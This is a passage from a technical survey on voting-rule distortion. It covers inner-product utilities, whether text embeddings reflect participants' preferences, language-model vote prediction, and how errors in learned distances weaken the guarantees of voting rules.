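With more candidates the exact figure seems to be open. Anagnostides and colleagues study cost functions for which a detour may be shorter than the direct way by at most a factor $\rho$. Squared distance has $\rho = 2$. They prove that Plurality Matching has distortion at most $2\rho^2+\rho$, which is 10 here. The inequality behind Plurality Veto does slightly better for squares. It pairs each voter $v$ with a voter $u$ so that $d(v,w) \le d(v,o) + 2\,d(u,o)$. Squaring the right-hand side gives

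$$d(v,o)^2 + 4\,d(v,o)\,d(u,o) + 4\,d(u,o)^2,$$

and the middle term is at most $2\,d(v,o)^2 + 2\,d(u,o)^2$. Each voter appears once as $v$ and once as $u$, so the total is at most 9 times the best candidate's. The best deterministic rule is therefore somewhere between 5.83 and 9, and knowing the distances is worth more than it was when the gap was between 3 and 1.

### Utilities as inner products

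Some systems use the dot product instead of distance, giving a voter with vector $v$ the utility $v\cdot c$ for a candidate with vector $c$. Recommender systems often work this way, as do models of how people rate language models' answers. If all vectors have length 1, the utility is the cosine similarity, and each voter most prefers a candidate in her own direction. If the lengths vary, her vector acts as a list of weights on the candidate's coordinates, and her favourite candidate may be far from it.

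Suppose the resident's ideal budget gives parks, roads and libraries the shares $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$. With the dot product as utility, her ideal budget gives her 0.38, and a budget that spends everything on parks gives her 0.5. Like a voter in Rabinowitz and Macdonald's directional theory, she prefers a candidate that takes an extreme position in the direction she cares about most.

Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik work out the distortion of voting rules under such utilities in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*. Distortion here is the ratio of total utilities that Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced. They assume that all coordinates are non-negative and that each vector's coordinates sum to 1. They also assume that every voter's vector is a mixture of the candidates' vectors, so that nobody gets zero utility from all of them. The limits depend on the number of dimensions $d$ and not on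 the number of candidates. Up to constant factors, they are:

| What the rule knows | Coordinates sum to 1 | Vectors of length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings and candidates' vectors, no randomness | between $d^2$ and $d^3$ | between $d^{3/2}$ and $d^2$ |
| Rankings and candidates' vectors, with a lottery | $\sqrt d$ | between $d^{1/4}$ and $\sqrt d$ |
| Rankings only, with a lottery | between $\sqrt d$ and $d$ | between $d^{1/4}$ and $d$ |

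It is not known whether any deterministic rule that uses only rankings can have a limit that depends on $d$ alone. If there is one candidate for each dimension, with all its weight on that dimension, the first column becomes the older model in which each voter's utilities sum to 1. That model's lower bounds of order $m^2$ and $\sqrt m$ then carry over with $d$ in place of $m$.

The deterministic rule that achieves $d^3$ shortlists the candidate with the largest coordinate in each dimension, then holds a plurality vote on the shortlist. A voter's coordinates sum to 1, so one of them is at least $1/d$. Because her vector is a mixture of candidates, some candidate has at least $1/d$ in that dimension, and so does the one shortlisted for it. Her favourite on the shortlist therefore gives her a utility of at least $1/d^2$. The winner gets at least $n/d$ votes, so its total utility is at least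 $n/d^3$, and no candidate's total can exceed $n$. The best lottery mixes a lottery related to the stable lotteries with one whose average vector is as close as possible to equal weight on every dimension.

Unlike bounds that grow with $m$, these bounds do not get worse when someone enters a copy of a candidate. Suppose a voter has utility 1 for one candidate and 0 for the others. If utilities must sum to 1, adding a copy of her favourite lowers her utility for each to one half, even though her taste has not changed. With inner products, the copy has the same vector, so her utility for it is also 1. This is an advantage when participants write the candidates, because near-copies are then common. The distance model has the same advantage, since identical statements are at distance zero from each other.

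These guarantees are weak for text, though, because $d^2$ is over 100,000 with 320 dimensions. Ordinary embeddings also have negative coordinates, which the model excludes.

### The safest candidate for given ballots, and two tests

A method tailored to the ballots at hand is more useful in practice. If a voter ranks $a$ above $b$, her vector $v$ satisfies $v\cdot(a-b)\ge 0$, so her ranking confines it to a region with flat sides. Total utility depends only on the average of the voters' vectors, so for each candidate and each rival, a linear programme can search the averages that the ballots allow for the one that maximises the ratio of the rival's total utility to the candidate's. The method elects the candidate whose largest ratio against any rival is smallest.

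Suppose the candidates are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and each has one vote. The first voter's first coordinate is between $1/2$ and $1$, and the second voter's is between $0$ and $1/2$, so the average first coordinate is between $1/4$ and $3/4$. Either candidate may have three times the other's total utility, and the programme can only report a tie. A similar method exists for distances, but its programme must also treat the distances between candidates as unknown. The method here uses the given candidate vectors, and incomplete rankings are enough. With vectors of length 1 the regions are no longer convex, so for cosine similarity the method can probably give only approximate answers.

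Ge and colleagues tried this on two datasets. For MovieLens, with 100,000 ratings of about 1,700 films, they fitted vectors for users and films to the ratings and drew random samples of 100 users and 25 films. For a survey in which 100 people rated five statements about abortion, they took the statements' vectors from a text encoder and reduced them to a few dimensions.

In both tests, the optimised rules had the lowest worst-case ratios, and their lead seemed to grow with $d$. Distortion fell for every rule as $d$ rose, although the theoretical lower bounds rise with $d$. Those bounds come from elections with candidates at the extreme corners of the space, and films and survey statements are probably far from those corners. Measured against the fitted utilities, even plurality did surprisingly well. But both tests assume linear utility, and five statements are a very small set of candidates,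 so the results are better evidence about the rules than about whether people's preferences have this form.

### Costs and utilities give different ratios

These utilities can be turned into costs by taking $1 - v\cdot c$. Ge and colleagues point out that these costs obey the triangle inequality when the coordinates sum to 1, so the bound of 3 applies. The costs can violate the inequality when the vectors have length 1, as the texts at 0, 45 and 90 degrees show. The candidate with the smallest total cost also has the largest total utility, but a rule with distortion 3 for costs can still do much worse for utilities.

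It isn't, because subtracting from 1 changes the ratios. If the best candidate has an average utility of 0.1 and the winner 0.01, the ratio of utilities is 10 and the ratio of costs is only 1.1. With averages of 0.99 and 0.9 it is the other way round. A distortion of 3 for costs guarantees that the winner's average utility $u_w$ and the best candidate's $u_o$ satisfy

$$u_w \ge 3u_o - 2,$$

which says nothing at all unless $u_o$ is above two thirds. When vectors spread their weight over many dimensions, inner products are far below that.

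The choice of ratio depends on where the scale has its zero. Distance has a natural zero, because a candidate at a voter's own position is at distance 0 from her. A measure based on inner products of vectors whose coordinates sum to 1 would instead give the resident's own ideal budget a value of 0.62.

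## Whether text distances track what people prefer

Any distance between two embeddings is useful for voting only if people tend to prefer statements closer to their own. Encoders are usually trained for *semantic similarity*, or closeness of topic and wording, which does not ensure this. A voting rule needs *preferential similarity*, which means that a person who holds the view in one text would endorse the other. For example, a tenant and a landlord arguing about rent control may use the same words, so their texts can have high semantic similarity but low preferential similarity.

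### Eleven datasets and one test

The most direct test so far is *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, by Carter Blair, Ariel Procaccia and Milind Tambe. In each of its 11 datasets, people wrote their own statements and judged others. Three of the datasets are surveys from *Generative Social Choice* (2023), a project in which a language model writes statements to represent groups of participants. The other eight come from Polis and from Remesh, a similar platform.

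| Source | Datasets | Judgments | Participants | Statements | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys on abortion and chatbots | 3 | Ratings from 0 to 6 | 300 | 21 | 5,463 |
| Remesh | 3 | Agree or disagree | 882 | 3,049 | 62,757 |
| Polis | 5 | Agree or disagree | 280 | 888 | 1,390,771 |

Each comparison has a participant's own text, a statement she rated higher and a statement she rated lower. The encoder is right if it puts the higher-rated statement closer to her text. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

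Of the 1.46 million comparisons, 1.36 million come from a single Polis conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. Blair and colleagues average over datasets, so this conversation does not dominate the results. But averaging this way gives the same weight to four Polis conversations that had only 11 to 19 participants each, and whose test data contain four to six people each.

The best of 25 existing encoders, Sentence-T5-XL, ordered 65.2% of pairs correctly. Most of the others got between 56% and 63%, including two that their developers had trained to tell opposing views apart. Accuracy depended more on the dataset than on the encoder. Sentence-T5-XL got 81.1% on an abortion survey, where people wrote at length, but only 55.5% on a Polis conversation about Canadian electoral reform, where they wrote short comments. The distances do carry some information about preference, since participants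 on Remesh and Polis approved the fifth of statements most similar to their own texts 15 to 20 percentage points more often than the least similar fifth.

### Stance and wording

To find out where this information comes from, Blair and colleagues split each embedding into two parts at right angles to each other. One part, in a few dimensions, contains stance and values. The other, which they call nuisance, contains wording and style. Let $a$ be the embedding of the participant's text, $p$ that of the statement she prefers and $n$ that of the other one, with the subscripts $S$ and $\perp$ for the two parts. The difference between the two cosine similarities is then

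$$a\cdot p - a\cdot n = \underbrace{a_S\cdot(p_S-n_S)}_{\text{preference}} + \underbrace{a_\perp\cdot(p_\perp-n_\perp)}_{\text{nuisance}}.$$

Cosine similarity gives equal weight to the term for shared views and the term for shared vocabulary. People who share a view often use the same words for it, so the two terms have the same sign in most real data, and we can't tell from a correct answer which term produced it.

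Stance and wording affect similarity in opposite directions when an opponent uses a participant's words. Suppose stance makes up a share $s$ of each embedding's squared length and wording makes up the rest. A text with the opposite stance in the same words then has similarity $1-2s$ to the original, and a text with the same stance in unrelated words has similarity $s$. The like-minded text is closer only if $s$ is more than one third.

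One example in the paper compares two rewritings with an original text that begins "It should be legal. Religion has no place in politics". The first changes "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place" and leaves the rest unchanged. The second calls for secular legislation in the name of freedom, in mostly new words. The table gives the similarity of each rewriting to the original, and its last two columns are for the two remedies described below.

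| Rewriting | Sentence-T5-XL | After training | After a learned projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words, opposite stance | 0.87 | 0.79 | −0.74 |
| Same stance, different words | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.99 |

Blair and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate 875 of these *hard triplets* from participants' real texts. Sentence-T5-XL ordered 48.3% of them correctly, about the rate expected by chance. Three other widely used encoders ordered 26.7%, 8.2% and 6.3% correctly, though they had scored 58% to 60% on the natural comparisons.

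Blair and colleagues conclude that on natural data, the apparent preference signal in cosine similarity comes almost entirely from the nuisance part. That conclusion seems too strong. An encoder with $s = 0.3$ would fail every hard triplet, but stance could still decide many natural comparisons, because their wording is rarely as misleading. The hard triplets do show that the errors are predictable. For example, a critic who repeats a participant's sentence with a "not" added would count as one of her closest allies.

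### Training on hard triplets

One remedy is to train the encoder on the cases it gets wrong. Blair and colleagues collected 2,000 political and social issues, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote five opinions on each, from strong support to strong opposition. GPT-4o then rewrote a sample of these opinions in both ways. Training on 750 of the resulting triplets took less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor. None of the training texts came from the 11 datasets.

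A theorem in the paper explains why this should work. Each text's score is the preference term plus $\lambda$ times the nuisance term, so ordinary cosine similarity has $\lambda = 1$. If the nuisance term favours the wrong text on average among triplets with the same preference parts, then every $\lambda$ from 0 up to but not including 1 has a lower expected training loss than $\lambda = 1$. Under this assumption, increasing $\lambda$ slightly from 0 raises the loss, and because the loss is convex in $\lambda$, it then keeps rising. In the example above with $s = \frac14$, the like-minded text leads by $0.5 - 0.75\lambda$, so it scores higher when $\lambda$ is below two thirds.

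The synthetic triplets are built to meet the theorem's condition, but natural comparisons usually don't meet it, so the theorem does not guarantee a gain on them. On hard triplets alone, even a negative $\lambda$ may reduce the loss further, and the encoder would then favour texts merely because they use different words. Blair and colleagues stopped the training early to avoid this.

| Encoder | Natural, before | Natural, after | Hard, before | Hard, after |
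|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 68.6% | 48.3% | 80.0% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 63.0% | 26.7% | 78.7% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% | 61.1% | 6.3% | 32.8% |
| all-mpnet-base | 57.8% | 58.6% | 8.2% | 27.4% |

The gains on hard triplets are large, but GPT-4o wrote the test triplets with the same instructions as the training triplets, so the natural comparisons are a better guide to what a consultation would gain. On these comparisons, the trained Sentence-T5-XL did better than the original for 52% of the test participants and worse for 31%. Training on triplets in which wording and stance agree raised its accuracy on natural comparisons to 67.0%, so deliberately making wording and stance conflict accounts for less than half of the improvement.

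Some errors would remain with any encoder because the participants' texts reveal too little about their views. GPT-4o sorted 913 of the trained encoder's remaining mistakes and attributed about a fifth to such texts and 61% to similar wording. In Bowling Green, uninformative texts accounted for 73% of the mistakes.

This kind of training can also go too far. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, tested how well encoders find arguments for or against a given claim. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the best of the three tested, returned arguments for the wrong side 39.7% of the time, and training reduced this to 2%. But on a set of arguments written by GPT-5, the share of results with the right stance on the wrong topic rose from 5.6% to 12.9% after training. Sparacino and colleagues call this *topical collapse*. In a consultation, it would place someone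 who wants to close a school near someone who wants to close a road. More varied training examples reduced the problem, at least for the stronger encoders.

### A distance learned from votes

If some participants have already voted on a topic, their votes can show which directions in the embedding matter. Blair and colleagues left Sentence-T5-XL as it was and learned a linear map $L$ that turns each embedding into 20 numbers. A participant whose text has embedding $a$ then gets from a statement with embedding $x$ the utility

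$$U = -\|La - Lx\|^2.$$

Blair and colleagues fitted a separate map for each dataset and tested it on participants whose votes they had not used. The maps correctly ordered 77.6% of natural comparisons and 81.1% of hard triplets, although the training data contained no hard triplets. With about 50 labelled comparisons on a topic, the maps outperformed the encoder trained on hard triplets, and the gains levelled off at about 1,000. Accuracy rose with the number of dimensions only up to 20. Fitting the map to the trained encoder instead raised accuracy on hard triplets to 87.4% and left accuracy on natural comparisons almost the same, at 78.0%.

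A linear map can only select and reweight what is already in the embedding, so the original embedding must have contained a good deal of information about stance, which cosine similarity had mixed with everything else. This is evidence against the view that the encoders capture little besides wording.

The figure of 77.6% probably overstates a little how well the method works. Blair and colleagues split the data by participant, but in the surveys everyone rated the same few statements. The map could therefore learn from the training participants which statements are popular, which helps with new participants whatever their own texts contain.

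They also tested the distance model itself by changing one feature of it at a time.

| Scoring method | Natural | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance after one linear map | 77.6% | 81.1% |
| Inner product instead of distance | 77.9% | 73.3% |
| Separate maps for participants' texts and for statements | 77.0% | 73.7% |
| Nonlinear map | 73.5% | 66.5% |

A nonlinear map did worse on both tests, probably because it overfitted the training votes. Comparing distance with the inner product reopens the dispute between proximity and directional voting, because the inner product does not penalise candidates for being far from the neutral point. On the natural comparisons, the two versions are only 0.3 points apart, which is too little to settle the dispute. Distance does clearly better only on the hard triplets, which a language model wrote. The evidence is therefore consistent with the metric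 model, but people's actual judgments do not favour it over linear utilities, for which the known guarantees are much weaker.

### One person's order and everyone's distances

All these accuracy figures measure how well distances predict the order of two statements for the same participant. They cannot show whether the distances have a common scale across participants, which social cost needs. Blair and colleagues name this as the first limitation of their work.

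As an indirect check, they pooled all participants' ratings in the three surveys and computed the rank correlation between a participant's rating of a statement and the statement's similarity to what she had written. A correlation of 1 would mean that ratings and similarities put all the participant-statement pairs in the same order.

| Survey | Sentence-T5-XL | After training | After a learned projection |
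|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, first group | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Abortion, second group | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Chatbots | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.33 |

Both remedies help, but even with the best of these correlations, the distances could still be too large or too small for many people. In a separate test on Remesh, Blair and colleagues grouped participants by the embeddings of their comments. People agreed with comments from their own group only 5.6 points more often than with comments from other groups, and training raised the gap to 6.7 points.

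Another difficulty is that a participant's text may not reflect her position. Polis assumes that people agree with the statements they submit and does not ask them to vote on them. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, used participants' earlier votes to predict whether they would agree with their own statements. It had enough data for 6,980 statements and predicted disagreement for 18.5% of them. Such predictions are sometimes wrong, and some participants may have been testing an idea or asking a question. Still, a method that treats every statement as its author's ideal point will misplace some people before it measures any distance.

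Blair and colleagues think an embedding can help a platform show people a range of views. They advise against using one for binding decisions, citing *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025).

### Language models as predictors

A language model can also predict a participant's judgment directly from what she wrote, without using distances. *Generative Social Choice* describes such a test on the first abortion survey. GPT-4o received a participant's answers, her ratings of four statements and her reasons for those ratings, and predicted her rating of a fifth statement. Blair and colleagues used the same survey, so we can compare the methods.

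| Method | What it uses besides the participant's own answers | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-T5-XL | Nothing | 81.1% |
| Sentence-T5-XL after training | Nothing | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | Her ratings of the other four statements, with reasons | 87.4% |
| Learned projection | Other participants' ratings of the statements | 88.3% |

The embedding methods were tested on 30 of the survey's 100 participants and GPT-4o on all of them, so the last two rows are effectively tied. GPT-4o also did well on the comparison that the triplets leave out, identifying the higher rating 83.3% of the time when two people rated the same statement differently. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on the 0-to-6 scale.

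Results elsewhere are mixed. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) compared a language model's predictions of support for two recommendations with participants' earlier votes. The model predicted the correct side for 81% of participants on each recommendation, and its estimates of how strongly they supported it were off by 17 points for one and 20 for the other on a 100-point scale.

Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, used Brazilian volunteers' choices between pairs of policies from the two main presidential programmes of 2022. Language models trained on some of the choices predicted the rest better than a rule that assumes everyone picks the policies of the candidate on their own side of politics. Adding the models' predictions to a random sample of participants also estimated the whole group's preferences better than the sample alone.

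*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) is less encouraging. Human annotators and language models rated how well a summary of many opinions represented one person's view. Even the larger models' ratings correlated with the human ratings at only about 0.30 to 0.35. The task may be harder, since summaries of the same debate probably differ less from one another than statements for and against abortion do.

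### Predictions from votes alone

Polis makes its opinion map without using the text of the statements. It fills each missing vote with the average vote on that statement, reduces the table of votes to a few dimensions, and groups participants who are close together. Community Notes, the system on X in which users rate notes added to posts, goes further and predicts the missing ratings. According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will*, it learns a handful of numbers from the ratings it has. It predicts user $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

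$$m + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here $m$ is the overall average, $i_u$ measures how generous the user is, $i_n$ measures how popular the note is, and the product $f_u f_n$ measures how well their positions match. The roll-call model uses the same formula without $m$ and $i_u$.

Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, tested both kinds of method on 14 consultations from the platforms Polis, Remesh and Make.org. They hid 15% of the votes and predicted them from the others. A neural network that used only the votes was the most accurate. A simple text method was less accurate. It predicted that each participant would vote on a statement as she had on the closest statement she had already judged, using either a general multilingual encoder or the one that Blair and colleagues had trained. Models that start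 with the statements' embeddings and then learn participants' positions from their votes gave the best compromise between accuracy and a faithful picture of the group's opinions.

That picture can be wrong even when most individual predictions are right. In one illustration from Lequeu and colleagues, a method predicts 75% of the hidden votes correctly but lowers a popular statement's approval from 80% to 40%. They tested for this by checking whether each statement's approval rate, after a method had filled in the missing votes, was still statistically plausible given the votes people had cast. No method passed this check for more than 95% of the statements in any consultation. Accuracy on individual votes explained only about 5% of the variation in results on this check.

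They also compared approval rates within groups, such as those based on age or politics. Even with the best method, the rate for the worst-predicted group was off by 21.7 points on average. Part of this error probably arises because each group cast few of the hidden votes on any one statement. The plausibility check also assumes that the votes people cast are a fair sample of those they did not, which may be wrong if the platform chooses what each person sees. Even so, errors in the same direction for many participants add up in a total such as social cost.

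## What errors in a learned metric do to the guarantees

A rule that picks the candidate with the smallest total distance to the voters always picks the best candidate if the distances are exact. If they are estimates, it may pick a different candidate, and how much worse that candidate can be depends on the kind of errors in the estimates.

### Errors within a fixed factor

Suppose every estimate $\hat d(v,c)$ is at least $1/\alpha$ times and at most $\beta$ times the true distance. Let $w$ be the candidate with the smallest estimated total and $o$ the best candidate. Then

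$$SC(w) \le \alpha\sum_v \hat d(v,w) \le \alpha\sum_v \hat d(v,o) \le \alpha\beta\,SC(o).$$

The first and last steps of the bound use the limits on the errors, and the middle step holds because $w$ has the smallest estimated total. No step uses the triangle inequality, so the bound also holds for cosine distance.

If the estimates may be off by a factor of 1.5 either way, the ratio is at most 2.25. That is better than 3, the best that a deterministic ranking-based rule can guarantee, but worse than the 2.1248 that Cai and colleagues reach with a lottery. The ratio can be exactly 2.25. For example, every voter may be 1 away from $o$ and 2.25 away from $w$. If the estimates overstate the first distance and understate the second, both by a factor of 1.5, both estimates are 1.5 and the rule may elect $w$. Errors of a factor of 1.73 either way raise the bound to 3. If costs are squared distances,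 the errors are squared too, and the bound for a factor of 1.5 rises from 2.25 to 5.06, slightly below the 5.83 that no deterministic ranking-based rule can beat.

An additive bound also holds if the estimates for each candidate are off by at most $\varepsilon$ on average over the voters. The winner's average distance is then at most the best candidate's plus $2\varepsilon$, with one $\varepsilon$ for underestimating the winner $w$ and the other for overestimating the best candidate $o$. In the bus town with three candidates, the average distances are 3.6 million for A, 2.8 million for B and 3.8 million for C, so B still wins as long as the average error stays below 0.4 million. If the average error is as large as the best candidate's own average distance, the bound is again three times that distance.

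*A Bi-metric Framework for Fast Similarity Search* (2024) makes a similar assumption for search engines, that a proxy distance that is quick to compute approximates a slower true distance within some factor. A good algorithm then evaluates the true distance as rarely as possible. In a consultation, finding the true distance means asking a participant, so an organiser could use embeddings to draw up a shortlist and let participants vote on it. If the shortlist includes the statement with the smallest estimated total and Plurality Veto picks the winner from it, the winner's total is at most $3\alpha\beta$ times the smallest possible. If the estimates can be off by a factor of 1.5 in each direction, this bound is 6.75, which is weak, though in practice the vote may correct some of the encoder's mistakes.

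### Statements on the wrong side

If an encoder puts an opponent's statement right next to the voter, no fixed factor bounds its error, because $\alpha$ grows without limit as the estimated distance shrinks towards zero while the true one stays large. The hard triplets in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* are examples of this error. In the paper's example about religion and politics, the encoder's similarities of 0.87 and 0.82 correspond to straight-line distances of 0.51 to the opposing text and 0.60 to the like-minded one. After the learned projection, the distances are 1.87 and 0.14. If the projection is right, the encoder underestimates the first distance by a factor of 3.7 and overestimates the second by a factor of 4.2, so $\alpha\beta$ is about 15.5. If the like-minded text expresses exactly the participant's view, its true distance is zero and the ratio of estimated to true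 distance has no limit.

The additive bound doesn't help here either, because the error on the opposing text is 1.36, nearly the distance between two unit vectors at right angles.

A rule can tolerate very large errors if they affect few participants. *MAC Advice for Facility Location Mechanism Design* (Barak, Gupta and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) proves this for the point with the smallest total distance, and the argument also works when the choice is limited to a list of candidates. Suppose the estimated positions of a share $\delta$ of the participants may be arbitrarily wrong, while those of everyone else and all the candidates are exact. Let $D$ be the distance between $w$ and $o$.

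- By the triangle inequality, each misplaced participant can favour $w$ over $o$ by at most $D$ in the estimates. Since $w$ has the smaller estimated total, the other participants' total distance to $w$ exceeds their total distance to $o$ by at most $\delta nD$.
- The misplaced participants' true distances to $w$ and $o$ also differ by at most $D$ each, so $SC(w) \le SC(o) + 2\delta nD$.
- For each correctly placed participant, $D \le d(v,w) + d(v,o)$. Adding these up gives $(1-\delta)nD \le 2\,SC(o) + \delta nD$, which limits $D$ to $\frac{2}{1-2\delta}$ times the average distance to $o$.

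Together these steps give

$$\frac{SC(w)}{SC(o)} \le 1 + \frac{4\delta}{1-2\delta}.$$

| Share of participants misplaced | Largest ratio |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.22 |
| 10% | 1.5 |
| 18% | 2.13 |
| 25% | 3 |
| 40% | 9 |

Text therefore gives a better guarantee than rankings as long as the encoder misplaces fewer than a quarter of the participants. In the study of 119 Polis conversations, authors were predicted to disagree with 18.5% of their own statements. If 18.5% of participants were misplaced and everyone else's position were exact, the bound would be 2.17, but no encoder is that accurate. Barak and colleagues point out that one can estimate the share of misplaced participants, for instance by asking a sample of them to judge a few statements.

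The result covers misplaced participants but not misplaced candidates, such as a critic's copy of a popular statement with a "not" added.

It also covers only a single winner. Barak and colleagues give an example with two seats, half the participants at 0 and half at 1. The best slate has a seat at each point and a total distance of zero. If the estimates put a single participant extremely far away, the slate with the smallest estimated total gives that participant a seat, and everyone else shares the other. The paper's remedy is to require that each seat serve a minimum share of the participants. Suppose there are two seats, 1% of positions are wrong, and the organisers want each seat to serve at least 30%. If they consider only slates in which each seat serves at least 29%, and choose the one with the smallest estimated total, its true total is at most 1.33 times that of the best slate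 that meets the 30% requirement. Greedy Capture has a similar safeguard, because a candidate needs $n/k$ participants to earn a seat.

### Independent and shared errors

The bound for misplaced participants makes no assumption about how their errors are related, but its worst case occurs only when all the errors are in the same direction. Suppose 590 of 1,000 participants hold one view, 410 hold another, and there is one statement for each view. The encoder misplaces 100 people. If all 100 are in the larger group, perhaps because they write in a dialect that the encoder associates with the other side, the estimated split is 490 to 510. The smaller group's statement then wins, with a total distance 1.44 times the best.

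If the encoder instead misplaces each person independently with probability 10%, the larger group loses about 59 people and gains about 41, leaving it with about 572. The chance that it falls below 500 is negligible. In general, independent errors at a rate $\delta$ below one half shrink a lead by the factor $1-2\delta$, here from 18 points to 14.4, but don't reverse it in a large enough electorate.

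A smaller lead takes a larger sample to detect, and the size needed grows with $1/(1-2\delta)^2$. *Improved Algorithms for Clustering with Noisy Distance Oracles* (2026) gives the same factor for algorithms that get their distances only from a source with error rate $\delta$. Such an algorithm needs at least on the order of $nk/(1-2\delta)^2$ queries to choose $k$ centres for $n$ points with a total distance within any constant factor of the smallest possible. An error rate of 25% multiplies this requirement by 4, and an error rate of 40% multiplies it by 25. This matters more when each distance takes a separate question to a language model than when embeddings supply all the distances at once.

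With embeddings, an error in one participant's vector changes only her own distances, and other participants' errors may cancel it, but an error in a statement's vector changes everyone's distance to that statement. Suppose each distance has an independent error of about 0.3. With 500 participants, a statement's average distance is off by only about 0.013, and the worst of 500 statements is off by about 0.04. But if a statement's wording makes it look 0.05 closer to everyone than it is, averaging over more participants does not remove that advantage.

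Encoder errors probably have a large shared part, because they follow wording, which allies tend to share.

Errors in a learned metric do not always cancel, even when they are independent. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random error in a participant's vector is nearly at right angles to the directions that separate the candidates. By Pythagoras, an error of size $e$ then turns a true distance $x$ into about $\sqrt{x^2+e^2}$, which is larger. Suppose 300 participants are at 0 and 200 at 1 on a line, with one statement at 0 and another at 0.4. The statement at 0 has the smaller total distance, 200 against 240, but with errors of size $e=1$ the totals become about 583 and 556, and the statement at 0.4 is chosen instead.

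| Total distance to | Statement at 0 | Statement at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| True positions | **200** | 240 |
| Every position off by 1 at right angles | 583 | **556** |

The compromise now wins, although its true total is 1.2 times the other candidate's. Adding more participants in the same proportions would not change this. When $e$ is large compared with $x$, the estimate grows roughly with the square of $x$, so the rule moves from favouring the median to favouring the mean. A rule that sums squared distances avoids this problem, because each error adds the same $e^2$ to every candidate's total.

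People also make random errors when they vote, and these can help. In the large version of the two-voter example, half the voters are midway between W and X, and all of them vote for W. If they chose at random instead, about half would vote for X, who would win with about three quarters of the votes. *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2024) builds such randomness into the model and finds that the usual worst-case analysis is too pessimistic about Copeland and Borda.

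### Where zero is

Adding the same positive constant to every distance between two different points produces another metric. The triangle inequality still holds because a detour gains the constant at least twice and the direct path gains it only once. Voters' rankings stay the same, but the ratios between candidates' total distances change. In the two-voter example, the totals for W and X are 3 and 1. Adding 1 to each distance makes them 5 and 3, so the ratio falls from 3 to 5/3. Adding 10 makes them 23 and 21, a ratio of about 1.10.

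Adding the same constant to every distance does not change who wins under a rule that adds up distances, since every candidate's total rises by the same amount, but it does affect any claim about how good the winner is. An organiser might compute from embeddings that the winning statement's total distance is only 1.1 times the smallest. That could mean that the loss is small, or that the encoder puts all texts on the topic at roughly the same distance from one another. The figure cannot be compared with a distortion of 3, which is defined using true distances.

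Nothing in an encoder's training ties a distance of zero to full agreement. In the example about religion and politics, the like-minded text is 0.60 from the original, although the original's author would presumably endorse it. Subtracting 0.60 from every distance would bring that one to zero but put the opposing text at −0.09. The ratio of the two distances also depends heavily on the measure. The opposing text is 0.85 times as far away as the like-minded one under the encoder, and 13 times as far under the projection. Calibrating such distances would require collecting judgments from participants, including which statements they fully endorse.

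### Rankings for safety, text for the choice

A rule can use the estimates without relying on them for its guarantee. Kizilkaya and Kempe showed that every member of the veto core has a guarantee of 3, so a rule that elects the member with the smallest estimated total distance keeps that guarantee however bad the estimates are. In the bus town with four candidates, bad estimates could at worst lead this rule to elect A instead of B.

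The drawback is that the core may leave out the best candidate. Suppose W and X are 2 apart, 51 voters are midway between them and vote for W, and 49 voters are at X. The 51 are enough to block X, so W is the only candidate in the core. W's total distance from the voters is 149 and X's is 51, but even perfect estimates cannot lead to X being chosen. If the vote were tied, both candidates would be in the core and the choice would depend on the estimates.

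Berger, Feldman and colleagues (2023), in *Learning-Augmented Metric Distortion via (p,q)-Veto Core*, work out how much safety a rule has to give up to profit from good predictions. They assume that the rule sees the rankings and a prediction of the best candidate. A rule's *consistency* is its distortion when the prediction is right, and its *robustness* is its distortion when the prediction may be wrong. For any $\delta$ from 0 up to but not including 1, which here measures trust in the prediction, they give a deterministic rule with

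$$\text{consistency } \frac{3-\delta}{1+\delta} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{robustness } \frac{3+\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

| Trust $\delta$ | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 2.64 | 3.44 |
| 0.2 | 2.33 | 4 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 7 |

With two candidates, this follows from the formula $2/p - 1$ for a winner whom a share $p$ of the voters prefer to the best candidate. The rule elects the predicted candidate if it has at least a share $(1-\delta)/2$ of the votes. If the prediction is wrong, setting $p = (1-\delta)/2$ gives the robustness. If the prediction is right but the candidate has too few votes, its rival wins with a share of more than $(1+\delta)/2$, and setting $p = (1+\delta)/2$ gives the consistency.

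No deterministic rule can do better, even if it receives a prediction of every distance. Take $\delta = 0.2$, candidates X and W at distance 2 from each other, and 100 voters, of whom 41 vote for X and 59 for W. Suppose the prediction places the 41 at X and the 59 midway between the candidates. W's predicted total is then 141 and X's is 59, a ratio of 2.39, so a rule with consistency 2.33 must elect X. But the 59 may actually be at W and the 41 midway. X's total is then 159 and W's is 41, a ratio of 3.88, which approaches 4 in larger electorates. By the same argument at $\delta = 0$, a rule that always keeps the bound of 3 cannot guarantee less than 3 with perfect predictions.

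For more candidates, the rule is a veto rule in which the predicted candidate starts with $2\delta n/(1-\delta)$ extra points. Everyone's points are then scaled down so that they add up to $n$ again. Let $\mu = (1-\delta)/(1+\delta)$ be the share of the points that come from first places. Vetoes that remove first-place points pair voters as in Plurality Veto, which adds at most $2\mu$ times the best total. The other vetoes remove extra points from the predicted candidate.

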